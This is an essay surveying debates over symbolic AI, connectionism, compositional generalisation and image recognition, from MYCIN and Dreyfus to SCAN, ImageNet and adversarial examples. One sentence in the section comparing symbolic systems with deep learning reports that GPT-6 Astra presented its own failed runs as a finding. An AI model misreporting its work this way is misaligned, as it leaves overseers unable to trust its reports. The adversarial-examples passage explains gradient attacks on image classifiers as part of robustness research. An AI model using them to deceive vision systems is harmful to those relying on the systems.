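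The raters found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five Stanford specialists, 62.5% for the best of them, and 30% for the student. MYCIN's prescriptions covered every treatable infection, as did four of the other nine sets. MYCIN received 52 favourable ratings out of 80 and the best specialist received 50, a difference too small to show that MYCIN was better. The test does show that MYCIN could match specialists on this task once a doctor had examined the patient and written everything up.

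John McCarthy, another founder of symbolic AI, gave an example in 1984 of what MYCIN's rules left out. The program had no concept that a patient could die during treatment. If a user entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but by then the patient would have died of dehydration.

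XCON was the great commercial success. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University developed it for the Digital Equipment Corporation, which used it from 1980 to check customers' orders for VAX computers and work out how the parts should fit together. A job that had taken up to 90 days now took about 90 minutes, and by 1986 XCON had processed some 80,000 orders and was saving the company an estimated $25 million a year. But by the late 1980s it had more than 6,000 rules, and engineers had to revise about half of them every year because the products kept changing.

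Douglas Lenat thought that programs like these were brittle because they lacked common sense, and in 1984 he started Cyc to supply it. His staff wrote down facts too obvious for an encyclopaedia, such as that people stay dead once they die. Early on, Cyc queried whether a man called Fred was still a person while he was shaving, because he was holding an electric razor and people have no electrical parts. Lenat expected Cyc to contain enough knowledge by the 1990s to learn mostly by reading. By his death in 2023 it held tens of millions of facts and rules and had taken roughly $200 million and 2,000 person-years to build, but it still depended heavily on manual entry. It had some commercial uses but did not come close to general intelligence.

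Funding rose and fell with expectations. The mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for Britain's Science Research Council in 1973. His report, *Part I Artificial Intelligence*, found progress "even more disappointing" in the work meant to connect practical automation with the study of the brain. He blamed the explosive growth in the number of possibilities that programs had to search, and British support for AI shrank. In the United States, the Pentagon's research agency also cut its spending in the 1970s, after projects such as machine translation fell far short of their promises. These cuts became known as the first AI winter. A second began in the late 1980s, when companies found expert systems expensive to maintain.

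### Dreyfus and the first step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had predicted trouble long before. In his RAND Corporation paper *Alchemy and AI* (1965) and his book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that symbolic AI depended on assumptions that its researchers treated as axioms. They assumed, for example, that the mind follows formal rules, that all knowledge can take the form of such rules, and that the world consists of independent facts.

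Dreyfus distinguished knowing that something is so from knowing how to do something. Someone stuck on a puzzle may work through explicit steps, as GPS did, but a skilled driver or chess player mostly sizes up the situation and responds. What stands out to them as important depends on a background of bodily experience, goals and culture. Dreyfus did not think anyone could write that background as a list of facts, because using any fact sensibly already requires a grasp of the situation.

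Dreyfus later adopted the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's 1960s term "first step fallacy" for the assumption that an early success shows a field is on the way to its goal. His brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. Early AI gave Dreyfus many examples. Soon after their first programs worked, Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would prove an important new theorem and become world chess champion, but the chess prediction took four decades to come true.

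Many of the replies were personal. Simon called *Alchemy and AI* "garbage", and Papert arranged a chess match in which the program Mac Hack beat Dreyfus. The match embarrassed Dreyfus, who had mocked the chess programs of the day, but it had no bearing on his argument about common sense. McCarthy gave a better answer. He argued that a machine might represent knowledge in symbols even if people don't, so facts about human skill could not show that symbolic AI would fail. Newell and Simon maintained in their lecture that only empirical evidence could refute their hypothesis. This was fair, and the evidence from the next two decades mostly favoured Dreyfus.

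Still, critics can accuse any unfinished research programme of the first step fallacy, including those that later succeed. The accusation is informative only with some evidence about the later steps, such as whether each extension takes more or less work than the last. Dreyfus's main argument also concerned rules that people write down. A network that learns from examples doesn't need anyone to write those rules, so the argument would have to be changed to apply to deep learning.

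### The frame problem

McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a related difficulty in 1969. Suppose a program reasons in logic about a table with a red block, a blue block and a lit lamp on it. One of its rules is that after a block is put in a box, the block is in the box. After the program puts the red block in a box, it cannot prove that the block is still red, that the blue block hasn't moved or that the lamp is still on, because the rule covers only what changes. The programmer could add a rule for each property that each action leaves unchanged. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that means nearly 100,000 rules, because each action changes only a few properties.

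Researchers found good answers to this narrow version. STRIPS, a planning program from 1971, listed the facts each action adds and deletes, and left everything else unchanged. In 1991 Raymond Reiter gave a solution within logic that uses one rule for each property. Under that rule, the property holds after an action if the action makes it true, or if it held before and the action doesn't make it false.

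Both answers require someone to know all the effects of each action in advance. If the lamp's cord is wrapped around the red block, moving the block may pull the lamp off the table. A person sees that the cord matters and the block's colour does not. The program needs either a rule about cords or a way to pick out the relevant facts from the thousands it has without checking them all. This wider problem of relevance is close to what Dreyfus meant by background.

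### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew a different conclusion from the same history. He argued that general methods that use computing power have far outperformed methods built on human knowledge. Researchers tend to plan as if computing power were fixed, which would make adding their own knowledge one of the few ways to improve a system. That knowledge helps at first, but progress then levels off. Meanwhile, computing gets cheaper, and a simpler method that can use more of it pulls ahead.

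Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, the approach that Newell and Simon had thought unpromising. Success at Go took another twenty years and came from combining search with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems with built-in knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge. He concluded that researchers should build in only the methods for discovering things, not what people have already discovered.

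Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" argues against hand-built knowledge, and only indirectly against symbols. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit, and search was symbolic AI's central technique. His account of chess is also slightly oversimplified, since the designers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov, consulted grandmasters and built a good deal of chess knowledge into the way it scored positions.

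The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson* (Brooks, 2019), objecting that deep learning still depends on human ingenuity because people design the networks and assemble their training data. Sutton's own description of computer vision supports part of this objection, since it mentions that modern networks use convolution. Convolution applies the same small detector to every part of an image, so the designers have built in the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears. This assumption is a form of human knowledge, though much less than a hand-written theory of vision would contain.

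The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that scale "keeps winning" but asks which problems suit search and learning, and what to do about the rest. Sutton's four examples don't settle this, because they all come from fields in which a program's success is easy to measure. Later research has mostly supported Sutton within such fields. The encyclopaedia article *Bitter lesson* cites a review of twenty years of computer vision papers that fits his account, and a study of reinforcement learning in which general ways of stabilising training did better than improvements specific to reinforcement learning.

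### How far the comparison with deep learning holds

Extra computing power let symbolic programs search more deeply, which was eventually enough for chess. But people still had to write MYCIN's rules and Cyc's facts, so those systems grew only as fast as people could add to them. In deep learning, training turns more data and computing power into better performance, often on many tasks at once. Scores on the Remote Labor Index recently jumped across many kinds of freelance work without anyone writing rules for each kind, and no symbolic system ever improved so quickly across so wide a range.

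The two approaches look more alike in how they fail. MYCIN's advice on cholera looked as competent as its advice on meningitis, and in its report for Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra presented its own failed runs as a finding. In both cases the system lacked some piece of common sense, and nothing in the output showed it. SHRDLU could handle only its blocks, but a language model will attempt almost any subject, so it is harder to know in advance where such gaps will be.

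Symbolic programs and language models differ most sharply in who does the work of extending them. Newell's group had to write a new part of GPS for each kind of puzzle, Digital's engineers had to revise XCON whenever the company's products changed, and Lenat's staff spent decades entering common-sense knowledge by hand. Language models get most of their knowledge from text that people wrote for other purposes, so covering a new subject often takes no extra work from the developer. This is the best reply to the charge that deep learning commits a first step fallacy, because it means that many of the later steps now take less work.

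The reply is weaker for skills that text alone does not teach. Where no program can check a model's answers, people have to prepare examples or judge the results. Unless training on some professions carried over to the rest, each would need its own tasks and graders, constantly revised as the work changed, and developers would face much the same costs as Digital did with XCON.

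## Verb tenses and invented commands as tests of rule-following

A symbolic program follows rules that a programmer has written into it. In 1986 the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a small network to put English verbs into the past tense without giving it any rules, and critics disputed whether it had learned one. The argument has since moved on to babies, invented commands and language models. It matters for general intelligence because a rule covers new cases, on which a system that relies on similarity to past examples may fail.

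### A network that learned the past tense

Children learning English often go through three stages with the past tense. They first use a few common forms correctly, such as "came" and "went". Then they start to say "comed" or "wented" for verbs they used to get right, and add "-ed" to an invented verb such as "rick". Eventually they get the irregular verbs right again and keep "-ed" for the rest. Many psychologists took the middle stage as strong evidence that children learn a rule, since they can hardly have copied "comed" from adults.

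Rumelhart and McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, tried to reproduce these stages with a network that had no rule for forming the past tense. A single layer of adjustable weights connected units for the sounds of the verb to units for the sounds of its past tense. The network learned by Rosenblatt's perceptron learning procedure, and whether each unit switched on was partly random.

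The units form an unordered set, so Rumelhart and McClelland represented the order of sounds by breaking each word into overlapping triples. With # marking the edges of the word, "came" becomes #-k-a, k-a-m and a-m-#. They distinguished 35 sounds, so a network with one unit per triple would have 42,875 input units, as many output units, and about two billion connections between them. To shrink the network, they described each triple more coarsely, for example as a stop consonant followed by a vowel and a nasal consonant. They used 460 of these descriptions for the input and 460 for the output, which gave the network 211,600 weights. Verbs that sound alike share many descriptions, so training on "sing" also changes the network's output for "ring".

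Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, going through the list ten times. They then added 410 less common verbs, 334 of them regular, and went through all 420 another 190 times. The network did well on the first ten verbs until the others were added. For about 20 rounds after that, it favoured forms like "gived" over the correct past tenses of the common irregular verbs. Then it recovered, and by the end it made almost no errors on the 420.

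The last test used 86 rarer verbs that were absent from the network's training, 72 of them regular. The network could produce several answers for one verb, or none strong enough to count. For 48 of the regular verbs, it produced only the correct form. For 12 it produced the correct form and at least one wrong one, for six it produced only wrong forms, and for the other six it produced no answer. It also produced the correct irregular forms "wept" and "clung", though alongside "weeped" and "clinged".

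Rumelhart and McClelland compared the network to a honeycomb. A rule can describe the comb's regular shape, but the shape comes from balls of wax pressing against each other, and the wax contains no statement of the rule. They thought children might also know the past tense without having its rules stored in their minds.

### Pinker and Prince's criticisms

Pinker and Prince replied in 1988 with *On Language and Connectionism*. They praised the model for making precise predictions but argued that it failed at nearly everything it was supposed to explain.

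Rumelhart and McClelland reported that their model succeeded on 60 of 66 new regular verbs. From the same results, Pinker and Prince counted 24 failures out of 72. They counted as failures the six verbs for which the model gave no answer and all 18 for which it gave a wrong one. Rumelhart and McClelland left out the six and counted a verb as a success if the correct form was among the model's answers.

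The errors are more revealing than either count. The network produced "membled" as well as "mailed" for "mail", and "toureder" for "tour". It produced nothing for "jump" or "pump". Rumelhart and McClelland pointed out that young children also make mistakes, and in one classic experiment gave the regular form of invented verbs only 51% of the time. But adults have no trouble with "jump", and Pinker and Prince explained why the network did. A speaker who knows the rule can add "-ed" to any stem, whatever it sounds like, but the network only had weights for particular combinations of sounds and no way to represent "any stem".

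Other criticisms concerned the triples. The Australian language Oykangand has the words "albal", meaning straight, and "albalbal", meaning ramrod straight. Both break down into the same set of triples, so the network could not have distinguished them. It could learn to reverse all words, turning "pit" into "tip", as easily as it could learn to leave them unchanged, although no human language forms words by reversal. It also had to give "ring" and "wring" the same past tense, because they sound the same.

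Pinker and Prince's best point about children came from comparing their speech with the network's training schedule. The share of regular verbs in the training data jumped from 20% to 80% exactly when the network began to make childlike errors. In records of four children's speech, regular verbs stayed at around half of the vocabulary, with no jump before the errors began. Plurals also undermine the idea that such a jump causes children's errors. Few common nouns have irregular plurals, so children never go through a stage in which irregular ones dominate, yet a boy called Adam said "feet" nine times in the recordings before he first said "foots".

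This undermines the network as an account of how children learn, but it doesn't show that a better network would fail at the task. Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, tried an encoder-decoder, in which one network reads the input in order and a second produces the output piece by piece. They found that this design answers most of Pinker and Prince's criticisms without simplifying the task. Reading sounds in order solves the problem with "albal", for instance. To tell "ring" from "wring", the network still needs information about which verb the speaker means.

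The psychological question remains open. McClelland and Patterson argue that people acquire regular inflection gradually, and that a verb's sound and meaning affect how they inflect it. Networks predict both, whereas a rule that applies to every stem alike does not. McClelland was defending his own model. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) thought it "not clear who 'won'", but noted that the model had shifted the study of language towards its statistical structure.

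### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

Pinker and Prince had examined a single model. In the same year Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, tried to rule out a whole class of theories of the mind. Their argument has five steps:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. The explanation is that thoughts have parts. The mind builds both thoughts from the same representations of John, the girl and loving, and its processes respond to how those parts fit together.
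3. If a network's representations have no such parts, the network cannot explain why the two abilities go together.
4. If its representations do have such parts, and its processes respond to them, the network merely implements a symbol system.
5. So as a theory of thought, connectionism is either wrong or only a description of the hardware.

To support the first step, Fodor and Pylyshyn imagined someone who learns English from an enormous phrase book. This person might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, whereas any native speaker who can say one can say the other. Idioms such as "kick the bucket" are exceptions because their meaning doesn't come from their parts, but the step is hard to deny for ordinary sentences. It is less certain how far it extends to harder tasks. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural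 networks?* (2025) cites studies in which people combining unfamiliar rules relied on rules of thumb that a perfect symbol system would not use.

The second step is weaker than it looks. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts an objection by the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa, who argued that a machine can use separate symbols for John, Mary and loving without being systematic. It might write "John loves Mary" but never "Mary loves John". In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) accept that someone could build such a machine, but reply that its grammar would need an extra restriction, because a symbol system is systematic by default. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend on a preference for simple grammars. If training also tends to favour simple solutions,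 a defender of networks can make much the same argument.

Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist, challenged the third step by showing how a network can represent parts without a separate unit for each. In his scheme, each person and each role is a list of numbers. To represent "John loves Mary", the network multiplies each number for John by each number for the role of lover, does the same for Mary and the role of loved one, and adds the two sets of products.

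Suppose John is (1, 2), Mary is (3, 1), the lover role is (0.6, 0.8) and the loved role is (0.8, −0.6). Leaving out the verb, the activities of four units are then:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John as lover | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Mary as loved | 2.4 | −1.8 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Sum | 3 | −1 | 2 | 1 |

The network can recover who loves whom from the sum, even though no unit stands for John or for the lover role. Multiplying the first pair of activities by the lover role gives 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1, and the second pair gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. The result is (1, 2), which represents John. Using the loved role instead gives (3, 1), which represents Mary. If Mary loves John, the sum is (2.6, 1.8, 2.2, −0.4), and the same method works.

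In 1990, Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin replied that John is not literally present in those four numbers, and that nothing about networks in general makes them use this scheme. The second objection is stronger, because Smolensky had designed the structure himself. As Goodale and Mascarenhas note, Smolensky agreed that it takes considerable ingenuity to make a network do what a symbol system does almost automatically.

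Still, his scheme shows that networks can have structure. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, made the same point about several earlier models and concluded that structured representation could not be what divided the two sides. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) found it generally unclear whether the models that followed explained systematicity or merely implemented a symbol system, as the fourth step predicts.

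The fourth step is a serious objection for psychologists who want to know what thought consists of, but it matters much less to someone who wants to build an intelligent machine. Fodor and Pylyshyn agreed that a network can implement a symbol system, and a network that did so well enough to be generally intelligent would be a success for deep learning. But in deep learning nobody designs the roles and the multiplications by hand, so the network would have to learn something equivalent.

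### Babies and nonsense syllables

In 1999 the psychologist Gary Marcus, later a prominent critic of deep learning, reported with three colleagues that seven-month-old babies could learn a simple pattern and apply it to new sounds. For two minutes, some babies heard nonsense phrases with an ABA pattern, such as "ga ti ga" and "li na li", while others heard an ABB pattern, such as "ga ti ti". Then all of them heard phrases made from new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". In the first experiment, 15 of the 16 babies paid attention longer when the new phrase broke the pattern they had heard.

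The babies couldn't have used the frequency of particular syllables, since every syllable in the test was new. They also couldn't have relied only on noticing a doubled syllable, because another experiment compared ABB with AAB, and both have one. Marcus concluded that the babies had learned a relation between variables, such as "the third syllable is the same as the first", and that a common kind of network could not learn such relations.

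The network he had in mind had one unit for each syllable and learned to predict the next syllable. Rules like Rosenblatt's change only the weights of active inputs, so the weights from the input unit for "wo", which is off throughout training, never change. The output unit for "wo" learns only that "wo" never comes next. When the network is later given "wo fe", its training provides no basis for predicting "wo" again.

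Several researchers answered with networks that did distinguish the patterns. Jeffrey Elman first trained a network on a large set of syllables to report whether each was the same as the one before. After further training on the babies' patterns, it distinguished ABA from ABB with new syllables. Marcus objected that the "same or different" labels had supplied the crucial relation. Elman and Mark Seidenberg replied that babies, too, have heard repeated sounds for months before the experiment. Other models represented syllables by features of their sound, so a new syllable shared some input units with old ones.

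These replies show that a network can pass the test with the right earlier training or the right encoding, but not that babies pass it the same way. Marcus's argument holds for networks that treat each syllable as unrelated to every other, but is much weaker for networks in general.

### Jumping, walking and turning left

Verbs and syllables made for awkward experiments, because nobody could control what children had heard before. In *Generalization without systematicity* (2017), Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni avoided the problem by inventing SCAN, a small language of commands with exact rules. A network reads a command and has to write out the actions. For example, to carry out "walk twice after jump left":

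- "jump left" means turn left, then jump;
- "walk twice" means walk, then walk again;
- "after" means do the second part of the command first.

The correct output is therefore turn left, jump, walk, walk.

Lake and Baroni tested encoder-decoders, the same general type of network that Kirov and Cotterell used for verbs. When they divided the commands between training and testing at random, the networks were almost perfect. In a harder division, the training commands needed at most 22 actions and the test commands needed up to 48, and the best network got 20.8% right. In another, the training set included "jump" only on its own but the other verbs in many combinations, such as "walk twice" and "run left". The networks then had to combine "jump" in the same ways, and the best one got 1.2% right.

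The second result is understandable because, as *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) points out, the networks had memorised biases that really exist in the training set. "Jump" always appears alone there, and nothing in the data shows that it can appear any other way. People, however, assume that a new verb works like other verbs. Lake and Baroni gave the example of an invented adjective, "daxy", which anyone can use in countless sentences as soon as they learn it. They suspected that networks need so much training data partly because they cannot generalise in this way. If so, the failure bears directly on general intelligence as ARC Prize defines it.

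*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN does not necessarily require strong generalisation. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) used a fairer version of the test, in which the networks had to combine familiar words such as "jump", "around" and "right" in a new way. They generalised considerably more, but according to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), the experimenters still concluded that the networks had not learned to combine words by rule. Convolutional networks also did better than the original ones, but their mistakes were unsystematic, which suggests that they had not fully learned any of the rules.

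Changing the network's design helped. The 2019 paper on syntax and semantics describes a network that processes a word's meaning separately from its role in the command. This network did substantially better than other recurrent networks, but its designers had built in part of the distinction they wanted it to make, much as Smolensky had. It was still unclear whether an ordinary network could learn to be systematic from training alone.

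### Practice on many small languages

In 2023 Lake and Baroni used a standard transformer, the type of network behind language models, but changed its training through a method they called meta-learning for compositionality. Each training example was a short lesson in a new miniature language, followed by a question. A lesson might show that "dax" means a red disc, "fep" a green one, "kiki" a blue one, "dax blicket" three red discs and "fep blicket" three green ones. The question might be what "kiki blicket" means, and the answer is three blue discs.

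The words change meaning from one lesson to the next, so memorising them is useless. In every lesson, the network has to work out a rule from a few examples and apply it to a word that has so far appeared only by itself. This is the "jump" problem again, but now the network gets practice at solving it. The weights are fixed after training, so the network has to learn each test language from the examples it is given. Lake and Baroni reported that one version was perfectly systematic, and said they had successfully addressed Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

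Goodale and Mascarenhas tested that version on new questions. They kept one of Lake and Baroni's sets of rules, generated 100 complex phrases at random, and tried each one with every assignment of words to colours. The network was always right on 51 phrases, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25. The choice of colour should make no difference, but on one phrase accuracy was 62% when the new word meant green and 16% when it meant yellow. Shuffling the examples in the lesson raised both figures and narrowed the gap, though their order should not matter either.

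The network also failed outside the range of its training, in which every rule produced between two and eight discs. It could learn a word meaning "repeat three times", but not one meaning "repeat nine times", or even "repeat once". When Goodale and Mascarenhas left rules of length four out of a new network's training, the network could not reliably learn them afterwards.

They did not test people on these new questions, so the comparison with human performance rests on their strong suspicion that people would do better. That is hard to doubt for "repeat nine times". The network had also never learned anything except this task. Still, the experiment shows how misleading a good score can be. The network had learned something more general than a list of answers, since it was always right on about half the phrases containing a new word. But it had not learned the rule that the examples illustrated,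 which has no upper limit and ignores colour.

### Language models and what remains of the argument

A language model is trained on far more combinations of words than any of these networks, and it may get similar practice from ordinary text, which constantly introduces a name or a term and then uses it in new ways. This was not enough in 2023, when Lake and Baroni found that GPT-4 got only 58% on their task. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so that score is a poor guide to current models.

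Two later reviews, both from the summer of 2025, disagreed about how far language models had come. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* found the evidence for compositional ability, the ability to understand new combinations of known parts, "more positive" for language models than for earlier networks. It judged the remaining gap with people smaller than ever. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* maintained that neural networks still had no human-like systematic compositionality. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, since both papers found that networks still fall short of people.

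Models have improved again since then. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would be very hard to explain if networks could only repeat combinations in their training data. But the ARC-AGI-3 games are not a controlled test like SCAN, because nobody outside the company knows which combinations the model was trained on.

The design of transformers also weakens Marcus's argument from 1999. Their attention mechanism can find an earlier item in a sequence and copy it, whatever the item is. A transformer that has learned to copy the first item into third place can therefore continue "wo fe" with "wo", even if that phrase never appeared in its training data. A language model can do this even with invented words, because it represents them as combinations of familiar pieces. Copying from a given position is very close to what Marcus meant by a variable.

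Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that networks could not explain why minds are systematic. They never claimed that networks could not behave systematically, and that claim has not held up. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) separates systematic behaviour from systematic representations inside the system. SCAN and its successors measure only behaviour, so a model could pass them with representations like Smolensky's or with a large collection of partial methods that happen to cover the test.

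Their argument still holds in part, because nothing in the design of a network guarantees systematicity. A network has to learn it, and may learn it for only some combinations. In a simple symbolic program, the same rule handles "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", so anyone who has read the program can be confident that if it handles the first sentence, it will handle the second. A trained network has to be tested on the second sentence separately, unless researchers can find the rule inside the network and show that it applies to both.

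## Image recognition and the ten objections of 2018

While psychologists argued about verbs and syllables, deep learning won over most AI researchers by succeeding at image recognition. In 2012 a neural network beat every other program at recognising what a picture showed. Researchers then found that such networks often reached the right answer in ways no person would. By 2018 critics were arguing that the field had mistaken a useful technique for general intelligence.

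### The 2012 contest

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. In its 2012 competition, programs sorted pictures into 1,000 categories, such as "tabby cat" and "container ship". A program could make five guesses per picture, and the result counted as an error only if all five were wrong.

In the official ImageNet results, the SuperVision team of Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, from the University of Toronto, had an error rate of 15.3%. The runner-up, a group from the University of Tokyo, had 26.2%, and two more teams were within a percentage point of that. SuperVision used some extra training pictures, but its error rate was still 16.4% with only the supplied ones.

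SuperVision's rivals described each picture with features that researchers had designed, such as a summary of the edge directions in a small patch, and then trained a fairly simple classifier on those descriptions. SuperVision's network learned its own features from raw pixel values. It had 60 million parameters in five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, and trained for about a week on two graphics processors.

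The result influenced the field partly because every entry took the same test and the established methods clustered about ten points behind. The network also beat the runner-up in nearly all categories, according to a later analysis by ImageNet, so its lead did not come from a few easy ones. The result also suggested an obvious next step, since anyone could try a bigger network with more pictures and processors, whereas better hand-designed features required a new idea.

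*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reported that the network's first guess was still wrong 39.7% of the time on the 2010 version of the test.

### Changes too small to see

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. To find one, a program keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the pixels, searching for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found adversarial examples for every image they tried on every network they studied. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely separate pictures.

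Random noise reduced accuracy much less than adversarial changes did. When the noise was so strong that people could hardly read a set of handwritten digits, a network still got 51% of them right. It got none of the adversarial digits right, although people could read those easily.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a simple explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If a unit takes a weighted sum of n numbers, the weights have an average size of m, and each number can change by at most ε, then the most damaging change raises every number with a positive weight by ε and lowers every number with a negative weight by ε. This increases the sum by εmn.

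A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If m is 0.01 and ε is 0.007, a change too small to notice, the sum grows by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the sum by only about 0.03.

Goodfellow and his colleagues argued that deep networks behave enough like simple weighted sums for the same attack to work. The attacker uses backpropagation to calculate the slope of the error for each pixel, then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error. In their best-known example, a network labelled a picture "panda" with 57.7% confidence before the change and "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after it, according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018).

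Goodfellow and colleagues compared such classifiers to a "Potemkin village", a façade that looks convincing only from the expected direction. But they thought it somewhat misguided to blame deep networks in particular, because simple linear classifiers have the same weakness and a deep network can at least represent a function that resists these attacks. When they also trained a network on adversarial digits, its error rate on such digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though its average confidence in the remaining wrong answers was 81.4%.

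Adversarial examples show that a network can label nearly every ordinary picture as people do and still have very different boundaries between categories from theirs. They are weaker evidence about everyday reliability, because the image changes that cause these errors almost never occur by chance.

### Shape against texture

A shortcut is a cue that gives the right answers on the training data but fails when conditions change. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs) for a shortcut that could cause errors without an attacker. They made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and then chose one of 16 categories, and four networks classified the same pictures.

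When people chose either the shape or the texture category, they chose the shape 95.9% of the time. SuperVision's network, which became known as AlexNet, chose it 42.9% of the time, and ResNet-50, a more accurate successor, chose it only 22.1% of the time.

ImageNet seems to have encouraged networks to rely on texture. A network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to contain an object's outline, still had the right category among its five guesses for 70% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. When Geirhos and his colleagues repainted the pictures in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category, the figure for a network of this kind was only 10%. Training ResNet-50 on the repainted pictures raised the share of its choices that matched shape rather than texture from 22% to 81%. The network's design had not changed, so its preference for texture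 must have come largely from the training data.

Later work found problems with the test. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) points out that the misleading texture filled the background as well as the object, giving it an advantage. People also answered by clicking on icons showing outlines, which may have made them more likely to choose by shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the texture from the background raised ordinary networks' shape scores about as much as training on repainted pictures had.

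Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time instead of setting two against each other. They smoothed away the texture, or cut the picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3 by 3 grid breaks up the overall shape, and a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up the shapes of the parts. The table shows what share of its original accuracy each viewer kept. CLIP is a network trained to match pictures with captions.

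| | Texture smoothed | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% |
| CLIP | 95% | 96% | 76% |

The basic ResNet-50 could recognise objects without most of their texture, but not without the shapes of their small parts. So the 2018 experiment's conclusion that the network recognised objects differently from people was right, but its explanation of how was probably wrong. Better training removed much of the difference without changing the network's design.

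Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, reach a similar conclusion with cleaner images. ResNet-50's texture bias was 0.77 on the old test and 0.49 on theirs, where 0.5 means no bias toward either texture or shape. Two families of larger models, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, were biased toward shape.

### Vision models in 2025 and 2026

The evidence on texture is still mixed. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) finds that standard vision networks rely mostly on texture when it conflicts with shape, and that adding language to their training makes them rely more on shape. Its test also combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, so some of the same doubts may apply. But the benefit of language fits CLIP's results.

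*Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that language models that accept images performed well below human level. They did much worse on abstract shapes than on shapes of familiar kinds of object, while people were nearly perfect on both. Newer models have since replaced those tested. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), models had to name the colour of objects shown in unusual colours. They gave the colour in the picture for 64% to 79% of the unaltered images, so they usually relied on the picture, but not dependably.

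Adversarial examples have proved much harder to eliminate. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows that altered images can still make commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic name the wrong object. Classifiers trained to resist attacks are also less accurate on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 30 of them on ImageNet. On average, they classified 73.1% of unaltered images and 46.7% of attacked ones correctly, while the best ordinary classifier got 91.0% of unaltered images right. Part of that gap comes from older designs, but the resistant classifiers were still 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary ones of the same design.

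Resistance to attacks also doesn't make a classifier categorize images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 pictures on which two resistant classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers in the study matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The majority choice of other people matched a person's choice at least 85% of the time.

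The four classifiers' agreement with people had to average about 50%, because the two classifiers for each picture always favoured opposite labels and any answer a person gave matched exactly one of them. The figures near 50% therefore show only that none of the four agreed with people noticeably more than the others did. A fairer comparison used 17 other resistant classifiers that had played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. This gap is smaller but still real, and it was measured on pictures chosen to be divisive.

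### A useful technique mistaken for intelligence

Findings like these supported a broader charge against deep learning, which has four steps:

1. Deep learning fits a mapping from inputs to outputs, and the mapping is reliable only for cases that resemble the training data.
2. The celebrated successes of deep learning are on tasks where new cases do resemble the training data.
3. General intelligence includes coping with cases that do not.
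4. So those successes, however useful, are not evidence of progress towards general intelligence.

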